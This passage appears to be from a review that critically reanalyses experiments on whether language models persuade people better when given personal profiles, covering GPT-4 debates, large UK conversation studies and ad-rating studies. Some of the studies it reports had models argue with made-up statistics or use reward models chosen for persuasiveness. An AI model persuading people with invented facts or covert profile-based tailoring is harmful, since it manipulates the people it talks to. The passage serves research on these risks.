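Matched messages also did worse than generic ones on China sanctions, by 4.7 points. GPT-4 therefore seems to have used the profiles badly on at least two issues. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that it may misrepresent what some groups believe, or may reduce a varied group to its most common opinion and write a stereotyped message. The instruction to choose arguments that suit the reader's attributes may also have steered GPT-4 away from the argument that would have worked best on nearly everyone.

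Giving the model more attributes made little difference. Each additional attribute raised a message's effect by an estimated 0.13 points, with an interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.33. Going from one attribute to nine would add about one point, but the true figure could range from a slight loss to a gain of more than two and a half points. No single attribute was clearly more useful than the others. The tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but the study divided the sample in six ways, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

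*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) also compared messages tailored by a model with a single generic one. The AI messages changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and there was no evidence that the tailored messages were more persuasive than the generic one.

Teeny and Matz, who have found benefits from psychological tailoring, responded to Hackenburg and Margetts in a letter titled *We need to understand "When" not "If" generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion* (2024). They argued that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages and that simple demographic facts are a poor substitute for rich psychological data.

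In their reply, Hackenburg and Margetts accept the criticism that their personalization was weak, and their own check supports it. People who read a matched message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read a generic one to say that the message would be most compelling to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. But weak personalization can't be the whole explanation, because the matched and mismatched NATO messages had very different effects.

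Hackenburg and Margetts reject the criticism of their data. They say that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and that real campaigns have this information about voters but usually lack personality scores. That is a good reason to test demographics, but it doesn't show whether personality scores would have worked better.

### Personality profiles and ratings of advertisements

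Most of the evidence for psychological tailoring comes from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven studies with 1,788 participants in total, and only the last included generic messages.

In the first two studies, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as extraverts and introverts. The 591 participants indicated on a scale which ad in each pair was more effective. They tended to prefer the ad that matched their own openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but not their agreeableness. The scale only compares the two ads in a pair, so it can't show whether either would be more effective than an ordinary iPhone ad.

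Direct comparison might also exaggerate the effect by drawing attention to the contrast. To avoid this, Matz and colleagues had 320 people each read only one iPhone ad and one speech about climate change. Participants still rated matched texts as more effective, but matching had no clear effect on what they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

For the final study, the researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had. ChatGPT wrote each person an ad for a weekend in Rome and an ad for sneakers, tailored to whichever of three traits was most extreme in that person. Participants also rated a generic ad for each product, in random order. The comparison of the ads they saw first gave these differences:

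| Product | Effectiveness rating, 1 to 7 | Amount they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Weekend in Rome | +0.43 | +$117 |
| Sneakers | +0.17, not significant | +$5, not significant |

The estimate of $117 is very imprecise, with an interval of about $7 to $226. Comparing each person's answers to both Rome ads gave smaller differences of 0.24 on the rating scale and $58, though both were still significant. The intervals for the two products overlap a lot, so it isn't clear that tailoring works better for holidays than for shoes.

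The generic ads may also have been a weak benchmark. To produce them, Matz and colleagues told ChatGPT only to write a short ad for the product. In their published Rome examples, the generic ad has about 70 words and the three tailored ones have between 94 and 121. If that is typical, readers may have preferred the tailored ads partly because they described more things to do. Including mismatched ads of the same length would have tested this.

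More profile data didn't necessarily help here either. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT scores on several traits in early tests, it wrote a separate sentence for each trait instead of combining them, so they used only one trait per person.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, ran four studies on openness to experience with participants in the United Kingdom. Two studies, of 440 and 804 people, used real political ads from Facebook. The other two, of about 800 people each, used versions of political ads that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten to appeal to people with high or low openness. Each participant rated the persuasiveness of ten ads from 1 to 5. A language model had given every ad an openness score, and the researchers measured mismatch as the distance between the person's score and the ad's, in standard deviations:

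mismatch = |*z*(person's openness) − *z*(ad's openness)|

For each additional standard deviation of mismatch, ratings fell by 0.07 and 0.08 points in the two studies with real ads, by 0.01 with GPT-3's ads (not statistically significant), and by 0.03 with ChatGPT's. The abstract says that personalized ads beat "nonpersonalized" ones, but the studies had no generic version, so they compared well-matched ads with poorly matched ones.

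These figures allow a rough estimate of the missing comparison. If an ad with an average openness score is a fair substitute for a generic one, it differs from a typical person's openness by about 0.8 standard deviations. Matching a ChatGPT ad exactly to that person's openness would then raise its rating by about 0.02 points on the five-point scale.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade another 2,490 of every 100,000 people. But they count anyone who rates the ad above the midpoint of the scale as persuaded, and finding an ad persuasive is very different from changing one's vote.

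Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to cancel its effect. When Matz and colleagues told participants in the second iPhone study that an AI had written the ads for different personalities, the matching effects did not clearly change. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads in three studies and reached a similar conclusion.

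### Matching results and comparisons with human writers

One of the two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) matched ads to personality. In it, 400 people each rated a one-line phone ad aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. GPT-3.5 wrote half of the ads, and the rest came from earlier research. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's openness ad an average product rating of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else, and said they were more interested in buying the phone. People high in neuroticism did not respond better to the ad aimed at them, and if anything responded worse.

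This design compares different people's ratings of the same ad, and people high in openness may be more interested in a new phone no matter how the ad describes it. The openness result is therefore weak evidence that matching helped. Simchon and colleagues adjusted for such differences, and Matz and colleagues largely avoided them by using paired ads. The phone study also had no generic ad, so it provides no evidence that matching would beat a good general ad.

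When participants chose among all four ads, 51.1% picked one of the model's and 48.9% picked a human-written one. These figures include everyone, whether or not the ad suited their personality, so they mainly measure how well the model writes ads compared with human writers.

The second study used no profiles. Its 800 participants chose between ads by humans and ads by newer models, and preferred the AI ads 59.1% of the time. The AI ads included AI-generated images and relied on general techniques such as expert endorsement. Because the models, the images and the measure all changed between the two studies, the results don't show that models are better at general persuasion than at personalization, as the paper's subtitle, *From Personalization Parity to Persuasion Superiority*, might suggest. Meguellati and colleagues say that the effect sizes can't be compared directly.

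### Donations instead of opinions

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two studies, with 658 and 642 participants in the United States. Each participant read six short appeals for cancer research charities in the style of social media posts. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and humans wrote the other three, and each set contained a generic, a matched and a mismatched post. The studies measured what participants did with a ten-cent bonus, which they could divide among the charities or keep.

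The profiles covered age group, gender, political leaning and religiosity. A mismatched post was written for someone who differed from the reader on all four, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post meant for a young, nonreligious, left-leaning woman. This mismatch is larger than most errors in a real profile would produce.

In Study 1, matched posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and mismatched posts raised less. Study 2 gave a different result:

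| Study 2 | Generic | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of the bonus per post, all writers | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of the model's posts, 1 to 7 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Persuasiveness of human-written posts, 1 to 7 | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Matched posts raised significantly more money than mismatched or generic posts, which raised practically the same amount. Caffier and colleagues say that mismatched posts again did worse than generic ones in Study 2, which is true of the ratings and "likes" but not of the donations.

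The ratings of the model's posts follow the opposite pattern. Matched posts scored no higher than generic ones, while mismatched posts scored almost 0.4 points lower. Without the generic posts for comparison, this part of the study would have looked like a clear success for personalization.

The donation figures combine human and model posts, so it is hard to tell whether GPT-4.5 benefited from the profiles. Both studies used the same model posts but different human posts, so the model's writing can't explain why their results differed. In Study 1, students and graduates in behavioral science wrote for assigned groups, while in Study 2 ordinary people wrote for their own demographic group. Caffier and colleagues think this closer fit explains the better result for matched posts. If so, the gain came mostly from people who knew their audience firsthand. But the effect of personalization on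 donations did not differ significantly between human and model posts, so the model's matched posts may have contributed too.

The sums of money were also tiny, with the gain of 2.6 percentage points equal to about a quarter of a cent per post. All six charities competed for the same ten cents, so part of the gain may be money that would otherwise have gone to another charity on the page.

### Why the results disagree

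The experiments differ in the profile data, the outcome, the generic message and the comparison, often all at once.

| Experiment | Profile | Outcome | Matched against mismatched | Matched against generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Attitude | No clear difference overall | No clear difference overall |
| Matz and colleagues, first six studies | Mainly personality and moral values | Ratings and willingness to pay | Matched better in most tests | Not tested |
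| Matz and colleagues, final study | Personality | Ratings and willingness to pay | Not tested | Matched better for Rome, unclear for sneakers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Ratings | Matched better in three of four studies | Not tested |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first study | Openness or neuroticism | Ratings and stated intentions | Matched better for openness only | Not tested |
| Caffier and colleagues, Study 1 | Demographics, politics and religion | Donations | Matched better | No clear difference |
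| Caffier and colleagues, Study 2 | Demographics, politics and religion | Donations | Matched better | Matched better |

Most of the favorable results come from comparing matched messages with poorly matched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts also found a difference in that direction, though it was a nonsignificant 1.7 points, so their study contradicts the others less than the abstracts suggest. But the choice of comparison can't explain all the favorable results, because matched messages also beat generic ones for the Rome trip and in the second donation study.

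The type of data is a less convincing explanation. Demographic profiles helped in the second donation study, and personality profiles helped to sell holidays but not sneakers, which is not what we would expect if tailoring needed psychological data. It is still possible, because none of these experiments had the same model write about the same subject using each kind of profile.

The choice of outcome measure doesn't have a consistent effect either. Ratings only weakly predict other outcomes. Simchon and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people rate a message and their attitudes or intentions, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. Matz and colleagues found stronger effects on ratings than on willingness to pay. In the second donation study, however, matching raised donations but had no clear effect on the ratings of either the human or the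 model posts.

The strength of the generic message probably matters more than these experiments can show. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to act as an expert in political persuasion when it wrote the generic message, which made the message difficult to improve on by tailoring. Matz and colleagues used much less demanding instructions for their generic ads and found a gain from tailoring for one product. Caffier and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 the same instructions for tailored and generic posts, apart from the tailoring itself, and readers found the two equally persuasive.

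The four political issues seem to fit this explanation, since matched messages fell furthest behind on the two issues where the generic message was most effective. This is weak support, because chance alone would produce part of the pattern. If random variation makes the generic message look unusually strong on one issue, the matched message looks worse by comparison.

Personalization won't necessarily have a larger effect with a more capable model. The model may use a reader's profile better, but it may also write a better generic message, and the effect grows only if the tailored message improves more than the generic one.

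## The GPT-4 debate experiment

Salvi and colleagues tested personalization in live debates. Participants argued with either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents had the participant's six survey answers on demographics and politics. GPT-4 debated under the same conditions with and without these answers, so the experiment can isolate their effect. The well-known 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion comes from a different comparison.

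### How the debates worked

The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States for 600 debates. Each participant filled in the survey, and the software then randomly assigned them an opponent, a topic and a side to argue.

| Opponent | Debates | People whose opinions the analysis uses |
|---|---|---|
| Human without data | 150 | 300 |
| Human with data | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4 without data | 150 | 150 |
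| GPT-4 with data | 150 | 150 |

In a "human with data" debate, only one of the two people saw the other's survey answers, so the analysis uses only the opinion of the person whose answers were shown.

Before learning their side, participants had a minute to rate their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

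To choose the topics, Salvi and colleagues started with 60 propositions and had 20 online workers rate each one. They dropped the 10 on which opinion was most one-sided and then the 20 that seemed hardest to debate. They sorted the other 30 into three groups of 10 by strength of opinion, measured as the average distance of the workers' answers from the neutral midpoint. With four kinds of opponent and three levels of topic strength, the experiment had 12 groups of 50 debates each.

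### How the researchers scored persuasion

A rise in agreement means different things depending on which side the opponent argued. The researchers therefore converted every rating into agreement with the opponent's side:

- If the participant argued for the proposition, the score is 6 minus their agreement.
- If the participant argued against it, the score is their agreement.

Suppose someone has to argue for school uniforms, and their agreement with that side falls from 4 to 3 during the debate. Their score rises from 2 to 3, which means they have moved one point toward the opponent.

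The software assigned sides regardless of what people believed, so many participants argued against their own opinion while their opponent defended it. "Persuaded" here means moved toward the opponent's side, which is broader than changing one's mind. For example, if a supporter of school uniforms has to argue against them and ends up supporting them more strongly, the score rises and this counts as persuasion.

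The statistical model estimates the odds of finishing above each point on the scale:

log [ P(final score > *a*) / P(final score ≤ *a*) ] = *k* + *s* + *t*, for *a* = 1, 2, 3 and 4

Here *k* is a constant for each cutoff, *s* depends on the initial score and the cutoff, and *t* depends on the kind of opponent. By assumption, *t* is the same at all four cutoffs. It is set to zero for a human opponent without data, so the odds ratio for any other opponent is *e* to the power *t*.

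### Results against human debaters

The 2024 working paper covers 820 participants, because 40 debates against a human with data had not yet taken place. Both GPT-4 groups were already complete, so their estimates hardly changed in the final article. The table shows how the odds of a higher final score changed compared with debating a human without data.

| Opponent | Working paper (95% interval) | Final article |
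|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.7% (+26.3% to +161.4%) | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.3% (−16.7% to +76.6%) | +21.9% |
| Human with data | −17.4% (−46.1% to +26.5%) | −15.7% |

Only GPT-4 with data clearly did better than a human without data. The intervals for the other two conditions include zero, but they are wide enough to allow for a substantial benefit or some harm.

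The shifts in opinion behind these odds were small. On the five-point scale, people who debated a human without data moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's side, while those who debated GPT-4 with data moved 0.14 points toward it. People who debated the other two kinds of opponent also moved away on average. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people partly persuade themselves by writing their own arguments first. The 0.14-point shift has an interval of about −0.05 to 0.33, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 with data won people over on average. It does show that people ended up 0.36 points closer to their opponent's side after debating GPT-4 with data than after debating a human without data.

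The final abstract also reports that GPT-4 with data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time "in debate pairs where AI and humans were not equally persuasive". This figure follows from the odds ratio:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

No participant debated both opponents, so a "pair" here means two different people. Suppose two people have the same initial score, and one debates GPT-4 with data while the other debates a human without data. If exactly one of them finishes above a given cutoff, there is a 64.4% chance that it is the one who debated GPT-4.

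The conversion is exact for a single cutoff but approximate for the full five-point scale. If the people who debated humans were spread evenly over the five possible final scores, an odds ratio of 1.812 would put the person who debated GPT-4 ahead in 49% of pairs and behind in 31%, with 20% tied. Excluding ties, that person would be ahead in 62% of pairs, which is slightly below the reported figure but above the 50% expected if there were no difference.

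### The gain from personal data

Both GPT-4 estimates use the same human baseline, so dividing one odds ratio by the other gives the personalization effect:

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Personal data therefore raised GPT-4's odds of persuasion by about 49%, according to the best estimate. For example, suppose that 40% of people finish above a given cutoff after debating a human without data. The odds ratios imply that 45% would do so after debating GPT-4 without data and 55% after debating GPT-4 with data, so the data would account for about 10 of the 15 additional percentage points.

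Personalization thus accounts for most of the estimated advantage, but its effect is much less certain than the headline suggests. The original article gave a P value of 0.04 for the difference between GPT-4 with and without data, just below the usual 0.05 significance threshold. In September 2026, Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error. With the right reference group, the P value is 0.07 and the interval for the 48.7% increase runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. In the example above, the effect of the data could range from making GPT-4 slightly less persuasive to adding about 20 percentage points.

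The correction also changed the conclusions. The researchers had called the effect of personalization "particularly remarkable", but they now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage exclusively to it. That caution seems right, though the data still suggest a benefit even with a P value above 0.05. Even a P value of 0.04 would have been fairly weak support for such a prominent claim.

This comparison is less certain than the headline result because the effect is smaller and each GPT-4 group had 150 people, while the human baseline had 300. If the true increase in odds were 49%, an experiment of this size would have only about a 45% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. For the customary 80% chance, each group would need about 350 people, still far fewer than the 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*.

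The corrected article still claims that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did. This claim depends on comparing the 49% increase in odds for GPT-4 with the 15.7% decrease for humans. The first odds ratio is about 1.76 times the second, but combining the published uncertainties gives a rough interval of 0.97 to 3.2. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so this claim is also uncertain, even though GPT-4 with data clearly outperformed a human without data.

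### How readers misread the headline

GPT-4 beat humans significantly with data and not without it, but this doesn't establish an effect of personalization. Judging by the corrected P value, the difference between the two results is well within chance.

A Springer Nature press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, encouraged this inference. It described GPT-4 without personal data as "indistinguishable" from humans, although the interval allows for an increase of more than 70% in the odds. It also described GPT-4 with data as "64.4% more persuasive", which misreports the share of unequal pairs in which GPT-4 was more persuasive as a relative increase.

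The October 2026 preprint *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes the 81.2% figure inconsistently. Its introduction correctly describes it as a comparison with a human persuader who had no personal data. The methods section omits the word "human", and the discussion presents the figure as the gain from personalization.

The misreading also affected the preprint's sample size. Its researchers converted the odds ratio to a standardized effect, *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

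*d* = ln(1.812) × √3 / π ≈ 0.33

From this they calculated that they needed about 731 participants in five groups. Using the personalization effect of 1.49 would have given a *d* of about 0.22 and a sample of around 1,650. Neither figure really fits, because their experiment compared personalized texts with a neutral text, which the debates didn't have.

In that experiment, GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes by 0.055 points, almost the same as the 0.056 points for the neutral text. The researchers say they could not reproduce the finding that personalization makes texts more persuasive. But GPT-4 had a profile for every text it wrote, so the result is better evidence that these texts were unpersuasive than that the profiles were useless.

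### What GPT-4 may have done with the data

Salvi and colleagues measured features of GPT-4's writing such as pronouns, emotional words, analytical language and ease of reading, and found very similar distributions with and without profiling data. If the data helped, these features don't explain how. The differences between GPT-4 and humans were much larger. GPT-4 wrote more analytically and drew more on facts, while humans wrote longer, simpler texts and appealed more to similarity and trust. GPT-4's texts were shorter partly because the experiment limited it to one or two sentences per stage.

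Salvi's explanation is that the data changed which arguments GPT-4 chose. *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”* (Dolan, 2025) reports an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost in which Salvi gave the example of a debate on universal basic income. GPT-4 presented the policy to Republicans as a source of economic growth and innovation, and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality.

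This is plausible, and measures of style wouldn't detect it, since arguments about growth and inequality can have the same tone and reading level. But one example can't show that GPT-4 changed its arguments consistently or that the changes persuaded anyone. We would also expect similar style if the data made little difference to what GPT-4 wrote.

The debate format may have made the survey data more useful than they would be in an ordinary conversation. People usually reveal something about their politics and priorities when they argue for what they believe. Many participants here were defending a position they did not hold, so their messages were a poor guide to their actual views. A chatbot that can ask people what they think might gain less from survey data.

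### Topics with strong opinions

Dolan reports that GPT-4 with profiling data was especially effective on topics where opinions were weaker, and that its effect was smaller and not statistically significant on topics where opinions were strongest. The experiment is poorly suited to showing that personalized arguments work mainly on people who don't care much about the topic.

Each topic group contained only a third of the debates, so an odds ratio would have to be about 1.9 to be statistically significant. Even an effect as large as the overall 1.81 would usually be missed. The comparison was also with human debaters, so a smaller effect on some topics wouldn't necessarily mean that the data were less useful there.

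The groups are also questionable. Abortion and the death penalty are in the "low-strength" group, while school uniforms and arts education are in the "high-strength" one. The workers who rated the topics were not the people who debated them, and Salvi and colleagues found that the groups matched the debaters' own strength of opinion very poorly. Debaters who reported a strong opinion at the start were about as likely to change their rating, in either direction, as those who reported a neutral one.

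### Limits of the comparison with humans

The human debaters may have been a weak benchmark because many had to defend a position they disagreed with, which could have made their arguments less convincing. To test this, Salvi and colleagues checked whether human debaters were more persuasive when they agreed with their assigned side. They found no significant effect, and debaters who agreed with their side were, if anything, slightly less persuasive. This eases the concern somewhat, but a check within one group of debates could easily miss a modest effect.

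The time limit is a more serious problem for the comparison of humans with and without data. Debaters who received the six facts had to read them, think of a suitable argument and write it in the same four minutes as everyone else. The researchers acknowledge this. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a professional campaigner could do with the same facts and more time to prepare.

Participants also recognized GPT-4 about three-quarters of the time, and according to Dolan, those who thought they were debating an AI were more likely to move toward their opponent's side. Perhaps people find it easier to concede a point to a machine. Because participants guessed after the debate, those who had changed their minds may also have been more inclined to guess that their opponent was an AI.

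These problems should have little effect on the comparison between GPT-4 with and without profiling data. In both conditions, people were randomly assigned sides, and GPT-4 had the same amount of time and wrote in a similar style. The comparison's main weakness is the small number of people.

### Beyond the experiment

The debates used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the working paper's data come from December 2023 to February 2024. Newer models may argue better both with and without personal data, so the result is weak evidence of how large the personalization effect would be today.

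The profiles were also unusually easy to obtain, because participants had filled them in minutes earlier. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, computer scientist David Losada questions whether a persuader could obtain facts such as ethnicity and political affiliation in practice. Josep Curto, who teaches business intelligence, suggests testing other models and having the model collect the information itself. The experiment also included no mismatched profiles, so it could not measure how much errors in a profile would reduce persuasiveness.

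Salvi and colleagues suggest that their experiment may understate the risk. They gave GPT-4 only six facts and simple instructions, and they argue that someone with detailed behavioral data could achieve a stronger effect. The concern is reasonable, but the corrected result does not show whether the six facts helped at all, so it provides little basis for predicting what a larger profile would add. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study of written political messages, giving GPT-4 more attributes made little difference.

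### Reanalysis and replication

The code and data are public, as Curto notes, so other researchers can check the calculations and read the arguments. The most important reanalysis so far is the researchers' own correction, which came more than 15 months after publication. The original P value of 0.04 had already appeared in the working paper.

The preprint on training stages reused ten topics on which participants in the original experiment had changed their opinions most, but it did not repeat the debates. Not every topic had the same effect as before. The smallest shifts were on whether social media makes people stupid and whether officials should earn the minimum wage. Each topic had only 20 debates in the original experiment, five with each kind of opponent, so chance probably strongly influenced which topics ranked highest.

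Researchers could also use the public data to test Salvi's explanation directly. Without knowing which version of GPT-4 had written each argument, they could sort the arguments by subject, such as growth or inequality. If the survey answers changed what GPT-4 argued, its choice of subject should vary more with the participant's politics when it had those answers than when it didn't. Showing that those choices caused the extra persuasion would take a new experiment, with the arguments assigned at random.

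## Larger conversation experiments and the Reddit trial

The debate experiment had too few people to tell a large personalization effect from none. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments big enough to detect an effect of about half a percentage point. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated political statements from 0 to 100 and wrote their reasons. Most of them then chatted with a model that tried to move them toward an assigned position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive chats averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

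The 19 models ranged from an open model small enough to run on a laptop to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3. The statements covered 707 issues in areas such as housing, immigration and health care. Across these models and issues, personal data increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points.

### Three ways of using personal data

The researchers decided at random whether a model got personal data, and they tried three ways of using it:

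- In Study 1, they added the participant's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- In Study 2, they also fine-tuned models, which means training them further on examples. The examples were about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from Study 1. Around half of these came with the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
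- In Studies 2 and 3, they used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. In half of the conversations, it could take the participant's rating, reasons and nine other facts into account.

The table shows how many points personal data added. "Open" models are ones the researchers trained for conversation themselves, and "developer" models are ones their developers had already trained for it.

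| Study and method | Models | Effect of personal data (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, in the instructions, first chat | Open | +0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| 1, in the instructions, first chat | Developer | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, in the instructions, second chat | GPT-4o | +0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2, no persuasion training | Open | +0.25 (−0.42 to 0.91) |
| 2, fine-tuning | Open | +0.04 (−0.78 to 0.85) |
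| 2, reward model | Open | +0.91 (0.06 to 1.76) |
| 2, fine-tuning and reward model | Open | +0.99 (0.13 to 1.85) |
| 2, no persuasion training | Developer | −0.18 (−1.51 to 1.14) |
| 2, reward model | Developer | +0.81 (−0.53 to 2.15) |
| All three studies | All | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |

The Study 2 figures count the few people who dropped out during the experiment as not having changed their minds. The overall average implies that Study 3 also found an effect of roughly half a point.

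Without personal data, the models moved people by 8.5 points, so the data made them about 5% more persuasive. The effect is small, but its interval excludes zero, unlike the interval for the corrected debate result. It also excludes an average benefit of one point or more.

Personal data may help more when a reward model chooses the replies. For the open models in Study 2, it added an average of 0.95 points with the reward model and 0.17 points without it. The interval for the gap runs from almost zero to 1.6, so this is only a hint. The difference is plausible because the reward model had trained on 56,283 conversations with known outcomes and could have learned which replies work on which people, while a model with only a profile has to guess.

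### Compared with prompting and post-training

The same experiments used the same scale to measure the effects of different instructions and of post-training, which is any training after a model has learned to predict text.

| Change | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Personal data, all methods | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of a basic instruction | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
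| Reward model, open models | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Reward model, developer models | +0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

Compared with giving a model personal data, telling it to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about five times as much, and switching to a newer version of GPT-4o increased it about eight times as much.

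The comparison with post-training is less one-sided than the abstract suggests. The abstract's figure for post-training, a gain in persuasiveness of "as much as 51%", matches the gain from the reward model for the smallest Llama model in Study 2. That is a best case, whereas the 0.43 points for personal data is an average. The best case for personal data is 0.99 points, or about 10%. For the developer models, the ones most people use, the reward model added only 0.63 points, and that interval overlaps heavily with the one for personal data. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

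### Information that people volunteer

A model given no personal data still learns about the person during the conversation. Someone who opposes a rent cap will probably say why within a turn or two, and the model can then answer that objection as well as if it had read it beforehand. Participants in these experiments had also just written out their reasons, which made them easy to repeat. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of having the data at the start, beyond what the model learns as it talks. The total effect of knowing about the person could be much larger.

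A supplied profile should add the most information when it contains relevant facts that people tend not to bring up in conversation. For example, people arguing about rent caps will usually give their reasons but may never mention their age or how they vote.

If the effect was small mainly because people volunteered information, profiles should help more in written messages, where the reader can't reply. Hackenburg and Margetts found no such benefit from demographic profiles in their test of written political messages, but their profiles did not include reasons, so the comparison isn't exact.

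Drawing out more information didn't seem to help either. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also tested an instruction to elicit and listen to people's views before arguing, and another to appeal to their core moral values. Both did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. One likely reason is that the model states fewer facts when it follows these approaches. Across the different instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. On that estimate, the effect of personal data was about the same as that of one and a half more claims per conversation, though the researchers varied the instructions and did not directly vary the number of claims.

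An experiment could separate the two kinds of information by varying both. Half of the participants would talk freely, and the other half could only choose neutral replies such as "go on". Within each half, the model would get a profile for a random half of the people. With invented numbers, the attitude change might be:

| | Neutral replies only | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 6 | 8 |
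| Profile | 8 | 8.5 |

Here the profile adds two points when the person reveals nothing and half a point when they talk freely, because they have already volunteered most of what it contains. If it added half a point in both columns, volunteered information would not explain why it adds so little. The relevant measure is the change in the profile's effect, because free conversation could persuade people for other reasons, such as keeping their attention.

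A simpler option is to ask for people's opinions right after the model's first message. If a profile mainly provides a head start, its effect should be largest then and shrink over the next few turns. Researchers could also give the model somebody else's profile to test whether it can detect the error and adjust during a conversation, which a single written message doesn't allow.

### Two experiments that compared conversations with messages

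*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* included conversations as well as the tailored and generic messages, but its design can't show what a profile adds to a conversation because GPT-4 had the participant's demographic and political details in every one. In May 2024, 1,862 people in the United States took part in an experiment on immigration and 1,819 in one on schools. In both experiments, GPT-4 held six-turn conversations in which it either argued directly or asked questions to help people talk themselves into the new position.

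Direct conversation with a profile was about as persuasive as a single generic message without one. The researchers estimate that they could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed an effect of 0.43 points. The questioning approach, in which the model had a profile and also drew out people's own views, was often the least persuasive.

To see how the profile changed what GPT-4 wrote, the researchers also mapped the messages by similarity. The full texts of the tailored and generic messages formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 therefore seems to have used the profile to make much the same case in different words, whereas Salvi explained the debate result by saying that GPT-4 chose different arguments for different people. However, one-sentence summaries could hide smaller differences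 in argument, and the instruction not to mention the person's characteristics may have limited how GPT-4 could use them.

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) compared conversations with and without a profile, but had only 33 participants. Each participant had four debates with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and read two written arguments. In the "personalized" debates, the model had the person's age, gender, profession, education, main country of residence and Big Five personality scores. On average, people moved 0.48 points toward the model's side on a seven-point scale in these debates, and 0.78 points in the "simple" debates, where the model had no profile.

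| Type of debate | Average movement | Moved toward the model's side |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.78 | 43% |
| Personalized | 0.48 | 34% |
| Made-up statistics | 0.82 | 44% |
| Personalized, with made-up statistics | 1.15 | 51% |

Timm and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say the results strongly imply that personalization had limited or negative value. If we treat the groups as independent, the 0.30-point difference has an interval from about −0.96 to +0.35.

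In every debate, including the "simple" ones, the model started with the participant's initial rating and a short statement of their opinion, which is close to what the *personalized* group in Study 1 of the larger experiments supplied. The result therefore measures what demographics and personality add when the model already has the person's opinion.

The debates in the last row of the table combined personal data with made-up statistics, but they also used three copies of the model that discussed each reply in private before answering. The gain over made-up statistics alone is 0.32 points, with an interval from about −0.3 to +1.0, and the extra deliberation could explain it.

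Timm and colleagues noticed that in the personalized debates, the model used much of each reply to sympathize with the participant and restate their opinion. This left less space for evidence, and the larger experiments found that factual claims were associated with persuasion. A profile could therefore make a model less persuasive by leading it to include less evidence.

### AI against expert human persuaders

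*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with crowd workers, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1). The comparisons varied who the persuader was, how they prepared and how fast they wrote, but not what the persuader knew about the other person, so they don't estimate the effect of personalization.

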